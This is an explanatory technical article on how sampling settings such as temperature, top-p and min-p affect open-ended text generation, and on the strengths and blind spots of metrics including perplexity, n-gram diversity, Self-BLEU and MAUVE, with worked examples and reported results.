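# Measuring fluency, repetition and diversity in open-ended text generation, and the limits of MAUVE

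## How does a language model choose its next word, and what goes wrong?

Open-ended text generation means continuing a piece of writing when many different continuations would be acceptable, such as finishing a story from its first line or an article from its headline. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, does this one word or part of a word at a time. It computes probabilities for what could come next, and a separate rule, the sampler, uses them to pick one option. Depending on the sampler's settings, the same model and prompt can produce a readable page, the same sentence repeated forty times, or nonsense. Researchers summarise these differences with automatic scores, including perplexity (how predictable a text is to a model), counts of repeated phrases, measures of diversity, and MAUVE, which compares a body of machine text with a body of human text. Changing the sampler's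 settings can change all of these scores, even though the model stays the same.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3.1 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities add up to one and are called the next-token distribution.

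A model's probabilities for the next token can be concentrated on one candidate or spread over several. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) compares two prompts. When a textbook sentence about rainbows breaks off at "dispersion of", the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. When a fantasy scene breaks off at "The battle that ensued", the most likely token, "was", gets 70.3%, and "lasted", "between" and "left" get most of the rest.

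To write a passage, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. It does not revise earlier tokens, so a bad pick stays in the context for every later pick.

In translation or summarising, the input determines most of the output. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) call this directed generation in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, and contrast it with open-ended generation. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), who introduced the MAUVE score in *MAUVE*, write that open-ended generation has no "correct" output and that coherence, creativity and fluency matter instead. The sampler therefore has a great deal of influence over open-ended text.

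### The samplers

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. Beam search, common in older studies, tracks several partial texts at once and looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability. Ancestral sampling, which many papers call pure sampling, draws each token at random from the model's unchanged probabilities, so a token with probability 0.25 is chosen a quarter of the time. Most samplers used in practice fall between greedy decoding and ancestral sampling. They reshape the distribution, cut off part of it, or do both.

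Temperature does the reshaping. It is a number *T*, and it raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to one again:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperature sampling divides every logit by *T* before the softmax. At *T* = 1 the distribution is unchanged. Below 1, likely tokens become more probable and unlikely ones less so, and as *T* approaches zero the result approaches greedy decoding. Above 1 the distribution flattens, until at very high temperatures every token in the vocabulary is about equally likely.

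Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. The model then samples the next token from those that remain, called the candidate set. Truncation rules differ in where they set the cutoff.

Top-k sampling chooses the next token from the *k* most likely ones. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used it with *k* = 10 to write stories. Its weakness is that *k* stays fixed while the distribution changes. With *k* = 10, it may exclude most of the suitable nouns where hundreds would fit, and include nine unsuitable tokens after "dispersion of".

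Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, usually 0.9 or a little more, so the number of candidates varies with the distribution.

Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues designed for high temperatures, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's, typically 0.05 to 0.1. In their example sentence about a rainbow, a temperature of 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4%. Top-p sampling then raises it only to 38.2% because it keeps many worse tokens, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight" and raises "light" to 80.9%.

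Three more methods turn up often:

- Locally typical sampling, from Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, keeps the tokens whose surprise (the negative logarithm of their probability) lies closest to the distribution's average surprise, its entropy, until they cover a set share of the probability.
- Top-nσ sampling, from Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, keeps the tokens whose logits lie within *n* standard deviations of the highest logit.
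- Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that the text already contains. The original, from Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, divides those scores by about 1.2. A newer penalty called DRY, which Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) evaluate in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, touches only tokens that would extend a word-for-word repeat, so that a line break does not suffer merely for having appeared before.

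### Temperature before or after truncation

People often use temperature and truncation together, and the order in which they are applied matters. An invented example uses a model with a five-token vocabulary, the prompt "She opened the", a temperature of 2 and top-p with *p* = 0.85.

| Token | Model's probability (*T* = 1) | After *T* = 2 | *T* = 2, then top-p | Top-p, then *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
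| door | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| window | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| letter | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| drawer | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 | cut |
| sky | 0.03 | 0.09 | cut | cut |

At *T* = 1, the probabilities of "door", "window" and "letter" add up to 0.90, so top-p with a threshold of 0.85 keeps three tokens. Temperature 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales. If this happens before truncation, the same three words add up to 0.78, so top-p also keeps "drawer" to pass the threshold. If truncation comes first, it uses the original probabilities and keeps three tokens whatever the temperature. Temperature then only changes how probability is divided among those three.

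Applying temperature before top-p truncation adds only one token in the five-token example, but with a real vocabulary it can add tens of thousands. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show a step in a science-fiction story by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model where raising the temperature from 1 to 2 enlarges the top-p candidate set from 4 tokens to 51,845. They also point out that the order varies between popular programs. Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies it after truncation. The setting "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" therefore describes two different samplers, depending on the program.

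Min-p's candidate set also depends on temperature, but less, because its cutoff falls with the top token's probability. Top-nσ keeps the same candidate set at every temperature, as Tang and colleagues prove, because dividing all the logits by *T* shrinks each token's gap to the top logit and the standard deviation by the same factor.

### Loops at one end, gibberish at the other

In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues gave the classic description of two ways generated text goes wrong, both of which they called degeneration. They gave GPT-2 Large, a now outdated model with 762 million parameters, a mock news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the model was soon repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. With ancestral sampling, it drifted to "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a quotation that opens with "Lunch, marge."

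Meister and colleagues use a biased coin to explain why the most probable text is so bad. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but an ordinary sequence has roughly 60 heads and 40 tails. Always choosing the most probable token is like producing 100 heads. Human writing mixes predictable words with surprising ones, and Holtzman and colleagues found that it rarely has many high-probability tokens in a row. They also found that each repeat of a phrase made the next repeat more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, even randomly chosen ones.

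The gibberish comes instead from what Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have too much. If 2% of the probability at every step is on tokens that make no sense there, a 200-token passage will contain four of them on average, and fewer than one passage in fifty will contain none. Each one also becomes context for what follows, and the training text contained few such mistakes. This is the argument for truncation, and it has some theoretical support. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, though a sampled token may still be a poor choice.

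However, truncation can keep a model stuck in a repetition loop, as Chen and Wang (2026) show in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* Under ancestral sampling, the model always has some chance of leaving the loop. Under top-p 0.9, once the loop's next token reaches a probability of 0.9, it becomes the only candidate, and the chance of leaving at that step is zero. Applying a temperature of 0.7 first lowers this threshold to about 0.82. When Chen and Wang fed eleven open models spans repeated up to 200 times, between 71% and 100% of the spans locked in this way under top-p 0.9, and none did under ancestral sampling.

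Ginart and colleagues observe in *LZ Penalty* (2025) that recent frontier chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding. But loops have returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model looped in 30% of its greedy answers to competition mathematics problems, against 4% for its larger teacher model. A higher temperature mostly stopped the looping, but the small model's answers stayed much longer than its teacher's, so they regard temperature as a stopgap. Weidmann and colleagues still found loops in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. When Roush and colleagues forced ten open models to write 16,000 tokens without stopping, nearly every text ended in a loop under top-p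 at temperature 1, while at temperature 2 the output was incoherent from the first paragraph. This test is harsher than normal use, but the two failures, repetition and incoherence, are recognisably the ones from 2019.

### Fluency, repetition and diversity

Fluency, repetition and diversity are different properties, though discussions of samplers tend to conflate them. Fluency is whether a passage reads as competent, coherent language. Repetition here means that a single text keeps returning to the same words. Diversity is how much the texts in a collection differ from one another. A model that returns the same excellent paragraph to every request is fluent and does not repeat itself within any text, but it has no diversity. A hundred texts that each get stuck on a different phrase are diverse but unreadable.

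Measurements on real text also show that less repetitive or more varied writing is not always better. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiments, ancestral sampling got stuck in loops no more often than human writers did, and its texts differed from one another at least as much as theirs did, yet it produced the least comprehensible output of any random sampler tested. Roush and colleagues added the DRY penalty to several samplers at temperature 1, again forcing the texts to run long. The share of texts ending in a loop fell from 95–100% to 27–38%, but another model's quality scores for the texts changed by at most 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

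No single setting is best for fluency, repetition and diversity, because temperature and truncation both control only how far down the list of probabilities the model may pick. Going further down helps the model escape repetition loops and makes texts differ more from one another, but it also lets in tokens that ruin sentences. Repetition penalties only partly solve this, since a strong penalty also suppresses words and formatting that should recur.

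The right depth also changes from token to token. In an example from Keskar and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Australia puts most of its probability on Canberra and a little on Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so a random draw can only do harm. A few words into a story, dozens of tokens might do equally well. Top-p and min-p adjust to the shape of the distribution, which helps, but a flat distribution can mean either that many continuations are good or that only one is good and the model cannot tell which. Pipis and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that standard training spreads probability evenly over options that a model cannot distinguish. A wide candidate set is right only when many continuations are good, but the probabilities look the same in both cases.

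The best decoding method depends on the task. For a question with one answer, variety isn't needed, so greedy decoding or something close to it is sensible, provided the model does not loop. But if someone uses greedy decoding to generate a hundred story openings from the same prompt, all hundred will be the same.

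## What do perplexity, repetition and diversity scores measure?

Each common score is a single number that tracks one property of a text or a collection of texts. Most of these scores date from 2018 to 2022, when researchers worked with GPT-2 and similar small models, but they are still used. *GUARD* (Ding, Garces Arias et al., 2025) reports several of them for six open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

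Two invented texts of twelve words each will serve as examples:

- **Looping text:** "the door opened and the door opened and the door opened and"
- **Varied text:** "the door opened and a cold wind blew the door shut again"

For simplicity, each word counts as one token. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, so a text of twelve tokens contains eleven 2-grams, ten 3-grams and nine 4-grams.

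### Perplexity of human text and of machine text

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average surprise (negative log-probability) over the text's *N* tokens, with each token's probability depending on all the tokens before it:

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 16 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens at every step.

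Suppose a model gives the opening words "the door opened and" probabilities of 1/16, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4. In the looping text, it gives every later word a probability of 1/2 because the phrase has already appeared. In the varied text, it gives the eight later words probabilities of 1/16, 1/64, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 1/16, 1/8 and 1/128. The product of all twelve probabilities is 2⁻²⁴ for the looping text and 2⁻⁴⁸ for the varied text. Perplexity is the inverse of the product's twelfth root, so it is 2² = 4 for the looping text and 2⁴ = 16 for the varied text.

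Test-set perplexity applies the formula to human text, using the model under evaluation. It measures how well the model predicts human writing, and lower is better. As Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, it involves no machine text, so it cannot measure how a sampler affects the output. Using the sampler's truncated probabilities would not help much, because a single human word outside the candidate set has probability zero and makes the perplexity infinite.

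Generation perplexity applies the same formula to machine text, usually with a separate scoring model. Pillutla and colleagues scored every system's output with GPT-2 Large, while Holtzman and colleagues used the generating model itself. The score for a collection of texts also depends on the method of averaging. For the looping text and the varied text together, averaging the surprises before taking the exponential gives 8, while averaging the two perplexities gives 10.

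Lower generation perplexity does not mean better text. In experiments by Pillutla and colleagues, human web articles had a perplexity of 12.6 under GPT-2 Large, while greedy text from GPT-2 XL, most of which ended in loops, had a perplexity of 1.3. Holtzman and colleagues had already argued that a good sampler should come close to the human value. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) still gives a formula under the name "generation perplexity" and interprets a lower value as better predictive performance, which is true only of test-set perplexity.

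For example, a reader of a story may well prefer "she takes the yacht to school" to "she takes the bus to school", but "yacht" is much less probable and raises the perplexity (Nguyen, 2021, *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, master's thesis).

The perplexity of human text depends on the kind of text and the model that scores it. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) reports a perplexity of 24.0 for human Wikipedia text under a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, about twice the figure for web text under GPT-2 Large. A fair comparison therefore requires human texts of the same kind and length as the machine texts, scored by the same model.

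The way we measure distance from the human perplexity can also change which decoding method appears closer to it. Pillutla and colleagues use the absolute difference. By that measure, greedy text from GPT-2 XL, 11.3 below the human value, is closer than ancestral samples, which scored 31.9, 19.3 above it. But perplexity is an exponential, so ratios suit it better. The ancestral samples had about 2.5 times the human perplexity and the greedy text about a tenth of it, so the greedy text is much further away on a logarithmic scale.

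### Repetition inside one text

Repetition frequency is the share of texts in a collection that end in a loop. Pillutla and colleagues define a loop as at least two back-to-back copies of a phrase of any length, while Holtzman and colleagues require three copies of a phrase of at least two tokens.

The looping text counts under both rules. If a length limit cut it off after ten words, it would end with two copies of a four-word phrase, "opened and the door opened and the door", and only the looser rule would count it. The looser rule alone also counts a text that ends "ha ha". Neither rule counts a text that stops looping before it ends.

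The score seq-rep-n, from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), measures how much of a text consists of repeats, wherever they occur:

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1-\frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The looping text has nine 4-grams but only four distinct ones, so its seq-rep-4 is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56. All nine 4-grams of the varied text are distinct, so it scores 0. Researchers compute the score for each text and then average over the collection.

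Seq-rep-4 also rises with repetition that isn't an exact loop. One greedy continuation in the 2019 paper says repeatedly that a basketball player "was named to" one team after another. The date changes each time, which prevents an exact loop, but the text still scored 0.277. Human Wikipedia text scored 0.006, and greedy text from the same paper's baseline model scored 0.442.

Counting single words in this way would show much less, because good writers reuse words constantly. In the same study, 49% of the words in human text had appeared in the previous 128 words, compared with 62% of the baseline model's predicted words.

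N-gram diversity combines three lengths in one number. It multiplies the shares of distinct 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams:

$$\text{diversity}=\prod_{n=2}^{4}\left(1-\text{seq-rep-}n\right)=\prod_{n=2}^{4}\frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The looping text has four distinct n-grams of each length, so its score is 4/11 × 4/10 × 4/9 = 0.06. In the varied text, only "the door" occurs twice, so the score is 10/11 × 1 × 1 = 0.91. A repeated 4-gram contains repeated 3-grams and 2-grams, so it lowers all three factors.

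The product also depends on length. Doubling the looping text to six copies of its phrase adds no new wording but lowers its score from 0.06 to 0.006. Ordinary prose also repeats more word pairs, such as "of the", as it gets longer, so comparisons need texts of equal length.

The name "diversity" is misleading because the score is computed for each text separately, so a thousand copies of the varied text would still average 0.91.

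### Variety across a collection

Distinct-4 pools the 4-grams of all the texts in a collection and reports the share that are distinct. The looping text has four distinct 4-grams and the varied text has nine. Both contain "the door opened and", so together they have twelve distinct 4-grams out of eighteen, a score of 12/18 = 0.67. Two copies of the varied text would score 9/18 = 0.5. Distinct-4 therefore falls both when a text repeats itself and when texts resemble one another, and the cause cannot be identified from a low score alone.

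Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, proposed, measures only the overlap between texts. BLEU is an older score for machine translation that compares a text with one or more reference texts. For each length *n* from 1 to 4 it finds the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in a reference, counting each n-gram at most as often as the reference contains it. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. Self-BLEU uses the other machine texts as the references and averages over the collection:

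$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{BLEU}\left(x_i;\ \text{all other texts}\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of texts. A higher Self-BLEU means the texts are more alike. Six of the varied text's twelve words occur in the looping text, as do four of its eleven 2-grams, two of its ten 3-grams and one of its nine 4-grams. The geometric mean of 6/12, 4/11, 2/10 and 1/9 is 0.25. Scoring the looping text against the varied one gives the same fractions, so the Self-BLEU of the pair is 0.25.

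Comparing every text with every other is slow, so Holtzman and colleagues scored a sample of 1,000 texts, each against the other 4,999 in the collection. Two collections need to be the same size for a fair comparison, because each additional reference can only add matches.

Self-BLEU barely rises when texts loop, as long as different texts loop on different phrases. When Pillutla and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small with greedy decoding, 94% of the texts ended in a loop and distinct-4 was only 0.07, compared with 0.88 for human text. Self-BLEU was 0.47, not far above the 0.38 for human text.

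A survey, *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), lists reports that Self-BLEU does poorly at detecting mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of text. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) describes a fault in the official Self-BLEU code, which drew the texts and their references from the same data only the first time it ran. The paper also reports Self-BLEU scores of exactly 1 for every model, which is the score any collection gets if each text is included among its own references.

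The Zipf coefficient describes the vocabulary of a whole collection. In large bodies of text, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, so that

$$\log(\text{frequency}) \approx a - s\,\log(\text{rank})$$

The coefficient *s* is the steepness of the best-fitting line. A higher value means the most common words make up a larger share of the collection. In the two example texts together, "the" and "door" occur five times each, "opened" and "and" four times each, and six other words once each. Fitting the line to these ten counts gives *s* = 0.93.

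That value happens to match the one Holtzman and colleagues measured for human web text, even though half of this collection is a loop. The coefficient depends only on word counts, so shuffling all the words in a collection would not change it.

Nguyen also discusses reverse perplexity, which takes more work because it requires training a new model on the machine texts and then measuring that model's perplexity on human text. If the machine texts cover only a narrow range, the new model predicts the rest of human writing badly and the score rises, so lower is better.

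### Coherence

Two different scores go by the name "coherence". The first, from *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, uses a model called SimCSE to turn the prompt and the continuation into vectors, then takes the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means SimCSE places the two close together in meaning. Human continuations scored 0.644. Text from a standard GPT-2 model scored 0.577 with top-p sampling and a slightly higher 0.587 with greedy decoding, even though the greedy texts were full of loops.

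The second appeared later the same year in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022), and *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) adopted it too. It is the average log-probability of the continuation under a scoring model, OPT, which reads the prompt first:

$$\text{coherence}(\hat{x},x)=\frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\hat{x}|}\log p_{\text{OPT}}\left(\hat{x}_i\mid x,\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_{i-1}\right)$$

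Here *x* is the prompt and *x̂* the continuation. Coherence is the negative logarithm of generation perplexity, with the prompt as context. If the invented probabilities used earlier came from OPT after some prompt, the looping text would score −log 4 = −1.39 and the varied text −log 16 = −2.77. Coherence and generation perplexity are therefore the same measurement when they come from the same scoring model.

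Researchers usually treat higher coherence as better, which amounts to treating lower generation perplexity as better. This can give repetitive text a high score. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* reports that, among continuations written by GPT-2 Large, beam search and greedy decoding produced loops but had the highest coherence, at −0.46 and −0.58, while top-p sampling scored −2.88. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) reports the same effect and explains that endlessly repeating a sentence is one way to stay on topic.

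Among texts that do not loop, the evidence for the coherence score is mixed. The same 2022 comparison includes contrastive search, which weighs a candidate token's probability against its similarity to the text so far. It had the best coherence of the methods that avoided loops, at −1.52, and five graders preferred its texts to those of top-p sampling by 64% to 20%, top-k sampling by 69% to 17%, and typical sampling by 71% to 14%. These margins suggest that top-p was the best of the three samplers and typical sampling the worst, but coherence ranks them in the opposite order. This is only weak evidence against the score, because the margins are close together and the graders never compared the three samplers directly.

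A predictable continuation on the wrong subject can have a higher log-probability given the prompt than a surprising one on the right subject. Subtracting each continuation's log-probability without the prompt would help to show what the prompt contributes.

Both versions of the coherence score remain in use, so a reported score is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it. In 2025, Ding and colleagues used the OPT score, while Cai, Lin and colleagues, in *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling*, used the SimCSE cosine, which they describe as comparing the generated text with a reference text.

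The table lists what each score compares and the value to aim for.

| Score | What it compares | Target | Value for human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-set perplexity | Human text with the model's predictions | Low | Does not apply |
| Generation perplexity | Each machine text with a scoring model's predictions | Human value | 12.6, web text (Pillutla and colleagues) |
| Repetition frequency | Each text with itself, then the share of texts | Human value | 0.2%, web text (Pillutla and colleagues) |
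| Seq-rep-4 | Each text with itself | Human value | 0.006, Wikipedia (*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*) |
| N-gram diversity | Each text with itself | Human value | 0.95, Wikipedia (*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*) |
| Distinct-4 | All texts pooled | Human value | 0.878, web text (Pillutla and colleagues) |
| Self-BLEU | Each text with the others | Human value | 0.382, web text (Pillutla and colleagues) |
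| Zipf coefficient | Word counts of all texts pooled | Human value | 0.952, web text (Pillutla and colleagues) |
| Coherence (cosine) | Each text with its prompt | Human value | 0.644, Wikipedia (*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*) |
| Coherence (OPT) | Each text with a scoring model's predictions | Human value, though papers usually mark higher as better | None in the 2022 comparison |

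### Why less varied text gets a lower perplexity

Generation perplexity mixes two quantities, and a short derivation separates them. Let *q* be the probability distribution over texts that a system produces, *p* the distribution of the scoring model, and *n* the number of tokens in each text. The logarithm of generation perplexity is the average surprise per token of the system's texts under the scoring model:

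$$\log \text{GenPPL}=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[-\log p(x)\right]$$

Adding and subtracting log *q*(*x*) inside the brackets splits the average in two:

$$\log \text{GenPPL}=\frac{1}{n}\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}+\frac{1}{n}\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[-\log q(x)\right]}_{H(q)}$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the system's distribution is from the scoring model's and is zero only when the two are identical. The second is the system's entropy, the average surprisal of its own texts, which is high when it spreads its probability over many texts. So a system can lower its perplexity by moving closer to the scoring model or by becoming less varied. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) uses this identity to criticise the evaluation of diffusion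 language models, which need not write from left to right.

A small example shows how the two terms can differ. Suppose only four texts are possible, each counted as a single token, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Entropy and divergence are in bits.

| System | Entropy | Divergence from scoring model | Generation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws texts with the scoring model's own probabilities | 1.75 | 0 | 3.4 |
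| Always writes the first text | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Draws all four texts equally often | 2 | 0.25 | 4.8 |

The system that always writes the same text gets the best perplexity, although it is furthest from the scoring model. In general, no system can have a lower generation perplexity than one that always writes the text the scoring model considers most probable. The most probable text is not typical, as the coin-tossing example in the first section showed.

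Small changes in entropy noticeably change perplexity. If the divergence stays the same and the entropy per token falls by 0.3 (in natural logarithms), perplexity drops by 26%. Pynadath and colleagues report that minor differences in entropy were enough to reverse the ranking of diffusion models.

The same algebra explains why a low test-set perplexity is a good sign. The test texts come from human writers and the probabilities from the model, so the logarithm of perplexity equals the divergence of human writing from the model plus the entropy of human writing. Changing the model doesn't affect the entropy of human writing, so perplexity falls only when the divergence does.

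Separating the two terms in practice requires an estimate of entropy. Pynadath and colleagues use unigram entropy, which depends only on how often each token occurs in a text:

$$\tilde{H}=-\sum_{w}\hat{p}(w)\log\hat{p}(w)$$

Here *p̂*(*w*) is the share of the text's tokens that are *w*. The looping text uses four words equally often, so its unigram entropy is log 4 = 1.39, while the varied text scores 2.25. Most of the human web texts Pynadath and colleagues measured fell between 5.2 and 5.7. Like the Zipf coefficient, unigram entropy ignores word order, so a shuffled text scores the same as the original. They therefore have to assume that unigram entropy ranks systems in the same order as the true entropy would.

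The identity also measures distance from the scoring model, which only approximates human writing. If the scoring model assigns high probability to poor writing or models the subject badly, a system gets a better score by sharing those faults.

### Gibberish with a human perplexity

Since neither very low nor very high perplexity is desirable, many researchers tune a sampler until its perplexity matches that of human text. Pillutla and colleagues built an adversarial decoder to show how this can fail. It picks the first 15% of a text's tokens completely at random from the vocabulary, then chooses each remaining token to bring the text's running perplexity as close as possible to that of human writing.

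The output is gibberish, but it scored 12.554 with all four sizes of GPT-2, against 12.602 for human text. No real sampler in the experiment came as close to the human score. The other single-property scores for GPT-2 Large compare as follows.

| Score | Human text | Top-p (0.95) | Adversarial gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation perplexity | 12.602 | 13.499 | 12.554 |
| Zipf coefficient | 0.952 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
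| Repetition frequency | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.382 | 0.412 | 0.429 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.395 |

The GPT-2 Large gibberish is closer to human text than the top-p samples are on perplexity, the Zipf coefficient and repetition frequency, and only slightly further away on Self-BLEU. Of the five metrics, only Distinct-4 clearly distinguishes it from human text. With GPT-2 Small, the Zipf coefficient and Self-BLEU were also far from the human values, so they can detect some gibberish of this kind. The MAUVE score was 0.035 for the GPT-2 Large gibberish and 0.952 for the top-p samples.

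A rough calculation explains the low distinct-4. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and a token drawn at random from it has an average surprise of at least log 50,257, or about 10.8. The 15% of tokens that are this surprising contribute about 1.6 to the text's average surprise, which must come to log 12.55, or about 2.5. The other 85% can therefore average at most about 1.1, a perplexity of roughly 3. To make up for its random opening, the decoder has to fill the rest of the text with extremely predictable tokens, and such text keeps reusing the same short sequences. An average surprise of 2.5 can come from ordinary prose or from a burst of nonsense followed by a long stretch of near-repetition.

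## How do the scores change with temperature and truncation?

Raising the temperature or loosening the truncation threshold makes text less predictable and less repetitive. Generation perplexity, n-gram diversity and distinct-4 therefore rise, eventually exceeding the values for human text. MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text, rises at first and then falls. Experiments on GPT-2 first showed this pattern. Newer models also follow it, but they differ widely in how much the settings matter at ordinary temperatures and in how suddenly the text breaks down at high ones.

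### GPT-2

The best-known comparison comes from Pillutla and colleagues, who gave GPT-2 models the first 35 tokens of 5,000 web articles and let them write up to 1,024 tokens each. GPT-2 is far weaker than any current model, so the numbers are history, but they show clearly how each score moves. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

| Sampler | Generation perplexity | Repetition frequency | Distinct-4 | MAUVE |
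|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 30.1 | 0.002 | 0.916 | 0.878 |
| Top-p (0.95) | 13.5 | 0.006 | 0.870 | 0.952 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.2 | 0.881 | 0.100 | 0.026 |
| Human text | 12.6 | 0.002 | 0.878 | |

GPT-2 Large both generated and scored these texts, so the divergence term in the previous section's identity is zero under ancestral sampling. The perplexity of 30.1 therefore reflects entropy alone, about 3.4 nats per token if the score is the exponential of an average surprise. Top-p 0.95 divides each surviving probability by a number between 0.95 and 1, so it adds at most −log 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, of divergence per token. The logarithm of the perplexity still drops to 2.6, because top-p removes about a quarter of the entropy while discarding at most 5% of the probability at each step.

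Such a small share of the probability can have this large an effect because unlikely tokens are so surprising. A token with a probability of 1 in 20,000 has a surprise of 9.9, and drawing one like it every twenty tokens raises the average by nearly 0.4. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the surrounding text, since a nonsensical token also makes the next few tokens harder to predict. Under greedy decoding the average surprise is only 0.2, so the model gave its own tokens a typical probability of about 0.8.

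Repetition frequency hardly changes between ancestral sampling (0.002) and top-p (0.006), or about 10 and 30 texts out of 5,000. It jumps under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token and so can't leave a loop once the loop's next token is the most likely one.

Distinct-4 is higher for ancestral samples than for human text, which suggests a problem with the samples. Each token belongs to four overlapping 4-grams, so a single out-of-place token can make four of them unique. Top-p sampling lowers the score to just below the human value, and the loops in greedy decoding lower it to 0.100.

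MAUVE is highest for top-p sampling and lower for both ancestral sampling and greedy decoding. Ancestral samples contain gibberish that people hardly ever write, and greedy texts are mostly repetition. Pillutla and colleagues tried four top-p thresholds from 0.9 to 0.99 and reported the one with the highest MAUVE, which favours top-p on that metric. Still, the gap between top-p and ancestral sampling, 0.074, is about nine times the larger of their standard deviations over five runs. The best threshold was 0.9 for the two smaller GPT-2 models and 0.95 for the two larger ones. Human readers also found top-p text more human-like than ancestral samples at every model size.

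Other samplers show the same rise and fall in MAUVE. With locally typical sampling, GPT-2 Large scored 0.862 at a threshold of 0.2, 0.950 at 0.95 and 0.914 at 0.99. Beam search still scores lowest when it uses more beams. GPT-2 Small scored 0.040 with four beams and 0.049 with eight. Forbidding any repeated 4-gram raised the four-beam score to 0.438, still well below 0.655 for ancestral sampling and 0.906 for top-p, so repetitive loops were only part of the problem with beam search.

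### Newer base models

*Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a large sweep on seven base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions as chatbots do. The models, which include GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2, continued news articles, Wikipedia passages and stories for 256 tokens, producing 2.2 million texts. The table gives averages over all models and all three kinds of text, with MAUVE and n-gram diversity on a scale from 0 to 1. The coherence score is the OPT version, so the exponential of its negative is a perplexity.

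| Setting | Coherence | Same score as a perplexity | N-gram diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | −0.76 | 2.1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Temperature 0.5 | −1.20 | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Temperature 0.7 | −1.70 | 5.5 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Temperature 0.9 | −2.48 | 11.9 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
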